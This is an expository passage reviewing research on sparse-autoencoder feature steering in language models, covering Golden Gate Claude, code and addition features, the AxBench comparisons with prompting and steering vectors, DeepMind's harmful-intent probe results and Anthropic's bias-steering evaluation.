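Computer code gives a stricter test than talk about a bridge, because there are many ways to bring up a topic but a program has one correct output. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their smallest dictionary that is active on errors in code. They started with a Python function for adding two numbers that misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature was active on the misspelling and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero, invalid inputs and false assertions such as 1 == 2. The team concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

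The researchers then clamped the feature in both directions. At 3×, they gave the model a correct version of the function, with a call to add 1 and 2. The model wrote a false error message stating that Python cannot add two integers. At −5×, they gave it the version with the misspelling. The model normally predicts the error Python would report, but now it predicted the output 3, as if the bug were not there. When they also added the prompt symbol that starts a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. The researchers warn that this rewriting depends on the details of the prompt.

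This case is stronger evidence than the bridge because the same direction worked both ways. The positive clamp could have worked merely by steering the model towards the topic of error messages. That would not easily explain the negative clamp, where the model continued as though the function worked and gave the right sum. However, clamping to −5× does more than remove the feature. With the invented numbers from before, on a token where the feature has strength 15, setting it to zero changes it by 15, while setting it to −5× changes it by 115. Ordinary text never produces a negative strength, so setting the feature to zero would be a better test of whether the model normally relies on it to notice bugs.

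### Making 1 × 2 equal 3

Another feature in the same dictionary is active on the names of functions that perform addition. For example, it is active on "bar" when that function adds its two arguments, but not when it multiplies them. The same was true when "bar" called another function to do the arithmetic.

The team asked Sonnet for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. Normally it answers 2 and explains the multiplication. With the addition feature set to 5×, it answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its arguments, although the prompt contained the multiplication sign.

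To get 3, the later layers had to apply an operation to the two numbers in the program. This suggests that the feature determines which operation they perform, and that they take the numbers from elsewhere. However, 3 also follows 1 and 2 in counting, so the model could have produced it without adding. The model's explanation makes that unlikely, but a program that multiplies 4 by 7 would have been a better test, since only addition gives 11.

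For this feature, the team also had evidence that did not involve clamping. They computed attributions, which estimate how much the model's preference for one next token over another would change if a feature were turned off:

attribution of feature i = f_i(x) × (g·d_i)

Here g is the gradient, a vector that gives the change in that preference for a small change in each entry of x. A feature gets a large attribution if it is active and the output is sensitive to its direction. When Sonnet ran code with an addition function, the addition feature was among the ten with the strongest attributions. The estimate uses the feature's actual strength on that text, so unlike a clamp at 5×, it is evidence about normal use. It is still an approximation because it assumes that the output changes linearly as the feature goes to zero. On two other prompts, attributions correlated at about 0.8 with the effects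 of actually turning features off.

### Sufficient, but at what strength?

Anthropic concluded that features "causally shape the model's behavior" and are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The experiments clearly support the first claim, since adding the bridge direction at 10× was enough to make Sonnet talk about the bridge in unrelated conversations. The second claim needs more evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. Nobody had mentioned San Francisco to Golden Gate Claude when it brought up the toll, so the experiment shows what happens once the feature is active but provides little evidence about how the model comes to activate it.

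Che and Li tested how well a conclusion drawn from strong steering holds at normal strengths. They took a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when the model reads the name of an unfamiliar film, song, city or basketball player. Steering strongly with this feature raised the rate at which the model declined to answer from 33% to 79% on 400 questions. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model uses the feature to determine when to say that it does not know.

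They then edited only the last token of each name and compared two strengths. Setting the feature to its 95th percentile, near the top of its natural range, raised the rate of declining by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the much higher value reached in the published steering raised the rate by 12 points. They also paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the feature's value between them. Copying from the unknown name to the known one reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in behaviour, and copying the other way removed only 7%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. So a feature can track a concept and control the matching behaviour at high strengths, yet have almost no measurable effect at its normal values.

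Some features do pass these tests. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, Che and Li examined 147 features that track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Copying the features' natural values from "The nurse" into "The nurses", and the reverse, moved about 95% of the model's preference between "is" and "are". The failure in Gemma therefore does not mean that their method misses real effects.

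The equivalent experiment for the bridge would take a sentence about London's Tower Bridge and set the feature to the strength it has when the sentence names the Golden Gate Bridge instead. If the model then placed Tower Bridge in San Francisco, this would show that the feature is enough to change the answer at a normal strength. Templeton and colleagues reported no such test, and their remark about needing values outside the observed range suggests that this feature alone would only partly shift the model's answer.

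### Does the model need the feature?

Turning a feature up cannot show that the model depends on it. Sonnet might be able to answer a question about the bridge without feature 31,164,353, using its features for "Golden Gate" phrases and for landmarks. To find out, the team would have to set the feature to zero and ask Sonnet about the bridge.

In one experiment, Che and Li found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting the average activation on known names from the average on unknown ones. Copying its natural value into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer, but removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7%. The direction was nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, at least at the one token they edited. Later layers may compensate for a removal, so 7% could understate how much the direction normally contributes.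 In Gemma, copying a similar direction reproduced 27% of the difference, and removing it eliminated 61%. We would see a result like Golden Gate Claude whether the bridge feature is indispensable or one of several copies of the same information.

### Was the edit surgical?

When Anthropic launched Golden Gate Claude, it called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It contrasted this with telling the model to pretend to be a bridge, and with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data. The contrast is fair, because the team changed one number in the dictionary's description of each activation and knew which number it was.

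The formula for clamping holds the other features fixed, but the clamp still changes the activation along any feature direction that is not perpendicular to the bridge direction. In the invented example, the clamp adds 200 units along the bridge direction. Suppose the Alcatraz feature's direction has a dot product of 0.3 with it. The clamp then adds 60 units along the Alcatraz direction, which is three times that feature's maximum if its maximum is also 20. A feature with the same maximum and a dot product of 0.1 gets 20 units, as much as the strongest mention in ordinary text would give it. The later layers receive only the sum, which does not record which feature each unit came from.

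Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024) collected reactions to the demonstration. One user complained that it "breaks the model too much" because it misread questions as well as changing the subject, and wanted a slider to turn the feature down. Clamping the feature at every token is likely to cause misreading, since the later layers then process the question with the bridge feature active at each word. Anthropic had warned that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

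Some of the damage may come from the size of the push rather than from the bridge feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed Qwen3-1.7B along 50 random directions, as hard as in their strongest single-feature experiments. The model mostly kept to its task. In a smaller pilot with five random directions, for example, 31 of 40 soup recipes still had a recipe's structure and mentioned tomato or olive oil. But the variety of words fell to 65% of normal, the same as with a feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues did not report a random-direction control for the bridge feature. A random push would almost certainly not have made Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, but it would have shown how much of the misreading was due to the bridge direction in particular.

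### The labels as predictions

Templeton and colleagues chose each label only by looking at texts on which the feature was active. They then intervened on the feature in texts where it was inactive, and the effects matched the label. This is a good answer to the suspicion that strong steering proves little. They call it "compelling evidence" that their interpretations line up with how the model uses the features.

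The argument is strong because the match could easily have failed. The autoencoder learned to rebuild activations at one layer and had no information about what the model would write. If the later layers ignored the bridge direction, a large push along it should have produced garbled or unrelated text. If the push activated a pathway the model never normally uses, it would be hard to explain why training connected that pathway to bridges. The code features make this explanation even harder to defend, because an unused pathway would also have to turn multiplication into addition. Sonnet therefore probably makes some use of these directions when nobody is intervening, though the experiments do not measure how much.

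Jack Lindsey also reported more general evidence from a small, four-layer transformer in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, based on experiments he called preliminary. He set features to zero or doubled their strength on texts where they were already active. This worsened the model's predictions more than other changes of the same size did. Doubling stays much closer to the natural range than clamping at 10×, so the result is some evidence that models respond to dictionary features at normal strengths.

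Templeton and colleagues described features that steered the model as expected, but did not say how many they had tried, so the argument lacks a success rate. Before the paper came out, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, predicted that it would steer with cherry-picked features, and afterwards he accused the team of "streetlight demos". Mowshowitz reports that one of the paper's authors assured him the examples were not cherry-picked, and he points out that the team had published 3,000 random features. Readers can use those to judge how interpretable a typical feature is, but not how often steering with a typical feature has the effect expected from its label.

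The team acknowledged that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, though it had seen no evidence of this in Sonnet. Other researchers have since found such cases in other models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) compares two scores, both based on the tokens a feature most favours when the model's final matrix is applied directly to the feature's direction. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is turned up. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. A label based on the text that activates a feature can therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide to the feature's effects.

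The effect can also change with the strength of the edit. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature whose strongest activations come from disclaimers in which the model writes that, as an AI, it has no feelings. When they asked the unedited model about its nature, 88% of its replies contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature up should have kept that figure high, but at +500 it fell to 34%, and many replies were in a contemplative voice about the nature of thought. Most of them were repetitive, so this is not a clear example of a second meaning. A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave a clearer one, because the edited replies were as varied as normal text. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of replies, as the label predicts, but every reply was also written as "we", which the label does not predict.

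Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened their top 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind. The screen doesn't show that such switches are rare, because the text had already degenerated at the strengths where they would have appeared. For the bridge, Templeton and colleagues described the effect only at 10×. Replies to the same questions at 1×, 2×, 5× and 10× would show whether the feature's label stays accurate as the strength increases, and at what strength the model starts to mention the bridge.

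## An Eiffel Tower copy of the experiment, and tests against simpler methods

Outside researchers cannot rerun the bridge experiment because Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are not public. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) instead tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model that anyone can download, obsessed with the Eiffel Tower, and partly succeeded. He also scored the replies and compared them with those of a model that had only been told to mention the tower, which Anthropic had not done for the bridge.

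### Finding a tower feature

Louapre used dictionaries that others had published, which cover seven of the model's 32 layers, and searched their labels on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and testing features. All seven layers had features for the tower. He chose layer 15 because Anthropic had used a middle layer, and he found only one clear candidate there, feature 21,576. It is active on about 0.007% of tokens, most strongly on the last token of "Eiffel" in travel texts. Its highest observed activation strength was 4.77.

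A few trials on the website showed how hard it was to choose a strength. At 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when Louapre asked for business ideas, the model mentioned the tower only at 11, and at 8 its answer had at most a hint of French food and culture.

### Scoring the replies

To compare strengths across many prompts, Louapre used a scoring method that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had introduced for comparing ways of steering. A language model acts as judge. It gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

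score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three marks is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent and helpful reply that never mentions the tower scores 0. A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. With an ordinary average, the unedited model would have scored highest, because it loses marks only for leaving out the tower.

The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 instructions. Louapre used half of them for tuning and kept the other half for the final test.

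### A narrow useful range

Louapre first added the feature's direction at a range of strengths on 50 prompts. At strengths below 5, the replies were almost normal. Between 5 and 10, they began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. At higher strengths, the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E" and mentioned the tower less often. The best overall score was at 8.5. A typical activation at layer 15 has a length of about 15, so the added vector at that strength was a little over half as long as the activation it changed.

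This is 1.8 times the feature's observed maximum, whereas Templeton and colleagues used ten times the maximum for the bridge. Ten times the maximum would be 48 here, and almost anything above 20 produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain why such a high multiple worked in Sonnet. Multiples of the maximum may be the wrong unit for comparing models. At its maximum, the tower feature is about a third as long as a typical activation. Outsiders can't check the equivalent figure for the bridge feature in Sonnet, but if it were only 5%, ten times the maximum would also be a push of half the activation's length.

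On the 400 prompts he had set aside, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its average overall score was 0.44. The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the replies got a zero for something. (Louapre puts the share of prompts with a zero at about 20%, which presumably describes his later, improved versions.)

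For comparison, Louapre gave the unedited model a one-paragraph system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, telling it always to include a recognisable reference to the tower. The prompted model scored 1.67. The comparison is slightly unfair to steering, because the prompt asked only for a mention, and the steered model sometimes claimed to be the tower. Still, the task was to bring up the tower while remaining useful, and the prompt did this far better than editing the activations. Louapre did notice that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower just to satisfy the instruction, rather than working it into its answer naturally.

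### Clamping, and adding more features

Clamping the feature at 8.5 increased mentions of the tower without worsening the other scores. Clamping and adding differ only when the feature is already active, for example once the model has written "Eiffel". If the feature's natural strength at that point is 4.77, adding 8.5 brings it to about 13, well into the range that produced gibberish, while clamping keeps it at 8.5.

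That would explain an improvement in fluency, but the improvement Louapre saw was in mentions of the tower. He suggests, but did not test, that other features may suppress the tower feature when it is too strong and that clamping overrides them. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on Google's Gemma 2 models, where clamping scored 0.088 on average and adding scored 0.165. They also noticed that weak clamps had much the same effect as strong ones, which they called odd and did not explain. Whether clamping is better may therefore depend on the model, the concept or the details of the code.

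Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes word choice less random, and penalizing repeated tokens improved fluency further. Neither change involves the feature. Wu and colleagues had decided against a repetition penalty because it doesn't resemble normal use.

Louapre then steered with several features at once. He found 19 for the tower, dropped those in the earliest and latest layers, and used an optimiser to search for the best strengths for the remaining eight, which were spread over four layers. Steering with all eight, or with just two, scored only marginally better than steering with one. The optimiser may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy, or the features may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 share several top examples.

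Louapre's experiment hardly tests Templeton and colleagues' suggestion that a single feature needs an unnatural strength because the features that usually accompany it are missing, although the result seems to count against it. He deliberately left out features for Paris, towers and famous landmarks, which ordinary text about the Eiffel Tower would activate. The features he kept all represented the tower itself, mostly at different layers. A vector added at layer 15 stays in the residual stream, so it may already raise the activation of the tower feature at layer 19.

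Editing groups of different features can work better. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on facts about countries, in which researchers edited whole groups of features that are active together. They tried to change the country, the kind of fact, or both, and succeeded in 96%, 93% and 90% of cases. Editing only the most influential feature from each group still succeeded in most cases, with rates of 83%, 83% and 75%.

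### Seven concepts without a dictionary

Prompting does not edit activations directly, so it cannot replace every use of steering. Steering vectors are a closer alternative to dictionary features because they also add a direction to the activations, but they do not require a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues informally compared the two methods in an appendix.

They took seven features that had steered Sonnet successfully and that they could find with one or two example texts. They built a steering vector for each concept from much the same examples, using middle-layer activations at the last token. They then adjusted the strength of each vector by hand until they were convinced they had not missed a useful setting.

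The vector steered about as well as the feature for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. Only the feature worked for the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code.

The result is weaker than five to two suggests, because the team chose only concepts for which the feature had already succeeded. The seven therefore could not include a concept for which the vector works and the feature fails. Each vector also came from just one text on each side, so the concept may be only a small part of the difference between them, whereas the autoencoder had learned from a vast number of activations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better. They expect a dictionary to be useful mainly for discovering concepts.

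### AxBench

Wu and colleagues ran the comparison with more examples and many more concepts. They edited two layers in each of two instruction-following Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels that language models had written for the features in Gemma Scope, Google's public set of dictionaries for these models.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies without it. The methods that need training used these 144 texts, at a cost of less than a cent per concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues then steered the model on ten AlpacaEval instructions at 14 strengths. They chose a strength using five of the instructions and scored it on the other five.

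| Method | What it does | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction to include the concept before the request | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
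| Difference of means | Adds the difference between two average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that best separates the two sets of texts | 0.098 |

Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE features stayed between 0.14 and 0.19.

The difference of means beat the features even though the training texts put it at a disadvantage. The texts with the concept and the texts without it came from different models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, so each vector also contained a difference in style between the two models. The difference of means won by a modest margin, beating the feature in 59% of concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half.

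The ReFT-r1 row helps most in understanding why the features did badly. Like feature steering, ReFT-r1 adds a single direction at the same layer, but it scored more than three times as high. A single direction can therefore steer these models reasonably well, though the dictionary's directions were usually the wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues accept that the dictionary's poor performance is at least partly due to its feature labels, which they describe as skewed towards single tokens rather than higher-level concepts. A bad label lowers only the dictionary's score. If a feature for Spanish cooking is labelled "words about food", the other methods learn to produce text about food, while the feature gets low marks for producing text about paella.

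### Choosing features by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argue that Wu and colleagues tested too many features unsuitable for steering. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the words the model has read, from output features, which mainly influence the words it writes.

Their test for output features takes little compute. They find the 20 tokens that score highest when the final matrix is applied to the feature's direction. Then they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly, and check whether one of these tokens becomes a likely next word. One feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B gives "hair" a high score. Turning up this feature to a suitable strength led the model to continue a story with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

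In the first half of the model, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. When Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench test on the 9-billion-parameter model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE features at the same layers.

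Only part of this two- to threefold gain comes from the selection. In the rerun, the unfiltered features already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, perhaps because the sampled instructions were different or the judge was inconsistent. Filtering improved those scores by 86% and 21%. It also dropped a concept from the average whenever its feature failed the filter, whereas the scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. The result shows that some features steer well, but it doesn't help a user whose chosen concept has only a feature that steers poorly.

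The output score probably also misses some useful features. Middle layers had low scores of both kinds, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a middle layer. The Eiffel Tower feature is a clearer example. Neuronpedia's list of the tokens its direction most favours includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", but none about the tower. A test that looks for tokens about the tower would probably reject this feature, even though it made Llama claim to be a large metal structure. Presumably the later layers turn the direction into words about the tower, and multiplying the direction by the final matrix skips those layers.

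### Choosing better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the Gemma dictionaries but replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 forums on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag well if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely reached that share in other posts. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with very low output scores, and took the 50 best matches from each forum.

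Jørgensen and Hansen then clamped each feature at a range of strengths and chose the best strength for each. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen did differ in basing each choice on 15 instructions instead of five, which should make it less noisy.

For several forums, the features now scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. In one example of good steering, a model with an "alcohol" feature turned up correctly gave "Bonsoir" as the French for "good evening", then added a reminder to drink responsibly.

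According to the paper's full title, sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", but prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better. The comparison with LoRA also uses LoRA's published scores on the AxBench concepts, not scores on the new tags. The tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Easier tags are not the whole explanation, however, because the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the scores for including the concept. Steering's main remaining disadvantage was the damage it did to the rest of the reply. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research.

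The output score mattered little, since features still steered well when Jørgensen and Hansen selected them only by the posts that activated them. This conflicts with the finding by Arad and colleagues that what activates a feature is a poor guide to how well it steers. The two results may be compatible if the old labels were the problem. A label based on a feature's few strongest examples may describe a word, while a feature must respond to a topic to match hundreds of posts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features that correlate best with a behaviour is not the best strategy either. It finds that features close in direction to a linear probe for the behaviour steer about equally well, and suggests including these neighbours when a concept has split into several features.

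The disagreement over AxBench is mostly about how features and concepts are selected. Wu and colleagues measured how well a feature steers if you pick a concept from the published labels and trust the label. The replies measured how well the most suitable features steer, using concepts chosen to match them. Golden Gate Claude is like the replies, because Anthropic picked one striking feature out of millions. Selection is not always enough, though, as Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Louapre used, with a different set of dictionaries, and could not steer it well.

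### Google DeepMind's negative results

Besides steering, a dictionary might be used to detect harmful intent in users' requests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this use. They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on different kinds of requests, with disguises that had not appeared in the training data.

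They had expected the dictionary to do well here. A detector restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training texts, and should work better on new kinds of text.

Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A detector with a single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on the new requests, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded some information the task required.

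The dictionary did help the team find flaws in its data. For instance, requests from one source tended to end in brackets, and a detector could have learned to look for the brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods spotted such accidental patterns about as well.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their main concern was that if sparse autoencoders were a great advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They still expected the method to help with exploring puzzling behaviour in models.

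In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the team's work, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards measurable progress on practical problems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and linear probes, and designing new ones only when these have failed. By this standard, a dictionary is a tool to try later, when there is no obvious concept to prompt or probe for.

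### The best tool and a real unit

These rankings don't directly settle whether the features are units that the model itself uses. Prompting is the best way to make a model talk about the Eiffel Tower, but it works through whatever representations the model has, so we can't learn what those representations are from its success. Similarly, ReFT-r1's training rewards a direction for producing the right text, whether or not the model normally uses that direction for the concept.

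AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept, and found that good detection did not guarantee good steering. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Linear probes scored 0.94, among the best results, but were worse than SAE features at steering. The labelled SAE features scored 0.70. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training texts, detection rose to 0.92, but steering did not improve (0.157, against 0.165 for the labelled features). A simple count of words scored 0.91, so a method can do well at this detection task without much access to the model's concepts.

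The results from Google DeepMind bear more directly on whether the features are real units, because the team predicted that a few features would be enough to recognise harmful intent if the dictionary had captured the concepts the model works with. Smith and colleagues suggest that the prediction may have failed because the autoencoder missed a concept that the model has. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the dictionary correctly contains none and the linear probe succeeded by combining many other concepts. They also doubt that a model has a definite set of "true concepts" for a dictionary to find.

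A feature can fail at steering in a way that suggests the model does use it. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on the word "primary". Its output score is almost zero, and steering with it at moderate strengths did not make the model write about anything primary. At a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over. The feature is useless for steering, but this result is what we would expect if the later layers use it as a record that the latest word is "primary" and predict the next word from that.

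## Features for social bias and the side effects of turning them

Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the effect expected from its label, but a few conversations can't show what else changed. Five months after that demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described a broader test on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The team turned 29 features up and down and ran every benchmark on each one, so it could also catch effects that nobody had predicted.

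### The features and the benchmarks

The features came from the dictionary of 34 million features. Most concern social groups, discrimination or politics, with labels such as "gender bias awareness" and "pro-life, anti-abortion". An automated method wrote each label from texts on which the feature is active.

The team measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a large set of multiple-choice questions. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) gives an example in which parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a bad preschool teacher. Nothing in the text favours either answer, so the right choice is "not answerable". A second version adds that the woman had less experience and many bad reviews, which makes her the right answer. The bias score goes up when the model's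 answers agree with a stereotype more often than they go against it.

The team also used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and two knowledge tests, MMLU (many academic subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical research). The team estimated every result from ten sampled answers per question, so small changes could be noise.

### A safe range of strengths

The team tried nine steering strengths between −20 and 20, a range it calls arbitrary. Accuracy on MMLU changed relatively little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, and some settings made the model unusable. Results on PubMedQA were much the same. The team was surprised that accuracy began to fall sharply at about the same strength for all 29 features. We would expect this if the damage depends mostly on how strongly a feature is steered and little on the concept it represents.

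Anthropic refers readers to the bridge paper for its method, so the unit is presumably also a multiple of the feature's observed maximum. If so, the 10× used in the bridge experiment is outside the range in which Sonnet kept its general abilities.

### Which answers moved

Within the safe range, several political features strongly affected the questions they were supposed to affect. The table gives the change in the share of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers as the strength rises from −5 to 5. (Anthropic calls a fall from 25% to near zero a 25% decrease, so its figures are evidently percentage points.)

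| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 (from 32% to 50%) | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | not reported | +3.9 |

Turning the pro-life feature shifted the model's answers about abortion, as its label predicts. But it also shifted answers about immigration more than five times as far as turning the immigration feature did, even though the pro-life feature doesn't appear to be active on text about immigration.

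The immigration feature's full label describes the idea that immigrants or foreigners take jobs from native workers. The feature may be active whether a text endorses, reports or rebuts that idea. If so, turning it up would make the model bring up the subject without favoring a position, which could explain the feature's weak effect.

Two other features had a more useful effect. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also tended to lower all nine kinds of bias, but it slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ.

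Steering vectors computed without a dictionary can give similar results. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed a separate vector for each of eight BBQ categories in Mistral 7B, using 300 pairs of texts per category. The vectors raised BBQ accuracy by 12.8% on average, compared with 8.9% for a prompt asking for fair answers. They found the same trade-off as Anthropic. On their validation questions, the best steering strength raised BBQ accuracy by 13.6% but lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.8%. The average gain was 8.3% on a second bias test but only 1% on a third, StereoSet, which doesn't ask for multiple-choice answers. The vectors may therefore have partly changed how the model handles questions like BBQ's.

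### The "gender bias awareness" feature

The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) shows how this feature changes the model's response to one prompt. The model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". With no steering, it offered six endings, five with a female pronoun and one with a male one. At strength 5, it gave a single ending, in which "she answered politely". It then explained that "she" is a common convention because nursing has historically been a female-dominated field, but that there are many male nurses. At strength 12, well outside the safe range, it no longer mentioned the nurse and rambled about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

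The reply at strength 5 fits the label because it discusses gender and stereotypes, but it also uses the stereotyped pronoun and defends the choice. The BBQ result was similar. The gender bias score rose by 10% as the strength went from −5 to 5, although most people would expect an "awareness" feature to lower it. Anthropic suggests that the model may have put too much weight on gender in its answers. It also points out that a feature's label describes the topic of the texts on which the feature is active, not the direction in which it will push behaviour.

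The age bias score rose by 13%, more than the gender bias score did. The feature's label gives no reason to expect this, and the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age bias.

### Why the label and the effect can differ

Steering skips the encoder vector e_i, which sets when the feature is active, and adds a multiple c of the decoder vector d_i. If c is small, the change in some output score is approximately

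change ≈ c × (g·d_i)

where g is the gradient of that score, the same g as in the attributions for Sonnet's addition feature. The encoder vector does not appear here at all. The gradient depends on the later layers, and the autoencoder never sees those layers during training. A label based on activating texts therefore describes e_i, while the effect of steering depends on d_i and on everything that happens afterwards.

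The text a feature is active on and the effect of editing it are often related in practice, because a feature that is active on bridges has to help rebuild activations about bridges. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this relationship is not guaranteed. Suppose an edit moves activations in a direction that ordinary texts never do. We could add a term to the later layers that is zero on every ordinary activation and takes any value we choose in the new direction. The altered model would give the same output as the original on every ordinary text, so every correlation and label would stay the same, but the same edit could raise a score in one model and lower it in the other.

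The proof limits what the evidence can establish, but anyone with access to the model can avoid this limit by computing the gradient. Guo and colleagues computed it for features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They then set single features to zero and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction. The gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases where there was any effect. A linear probe, which extrapolates from how the feature and the output vary together across texts, was correct in only 17 to 35%.

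The probe's score looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as a miss. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that are active only earlier in the prompt.

The gradient also becomes unreliable when the edit is large. At a feature's observed maximum, it nearly always predicted the right direction of change. At five times the maximum, its prediction was off by more than half the predicted amount for most features. If Anthropic used the same unit here as for the bridge feature, five times the maximum is the edge of its safe range, so even the better method might not have predicted the rise in age bias.

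### Labels that hold at some strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually check a label only by turning up one feature to one strength. In their "steering grid", they vary the strength and push a single feature, several features together, or a random direction.

Turning the AI-disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B either up or down made disclaimers rarer. They appeared in 88% of replies with no steering. Turning the feature up made them rarer at 500 and eliminated them at 1000, while turning it down reduced them to 73% at −500 and 3% at −1000. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes a range of activation in which disclaimers occur, not a causal axis along which they increase.

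A peak in the middle is not enough to show this, since text at extreme strengths is often incoherent. Another feature from the same study, for metaphysical questions, also seemed to reverse at 1000, but 89% of those replies were repetitive loops or jumbled words. With a third feature, for humans creating art, the share of replies with philosophical vocabulary mostly rose with steering strength, from 0% at −1000 to 50% with no steering and 99% at 500, then fell to 92%.

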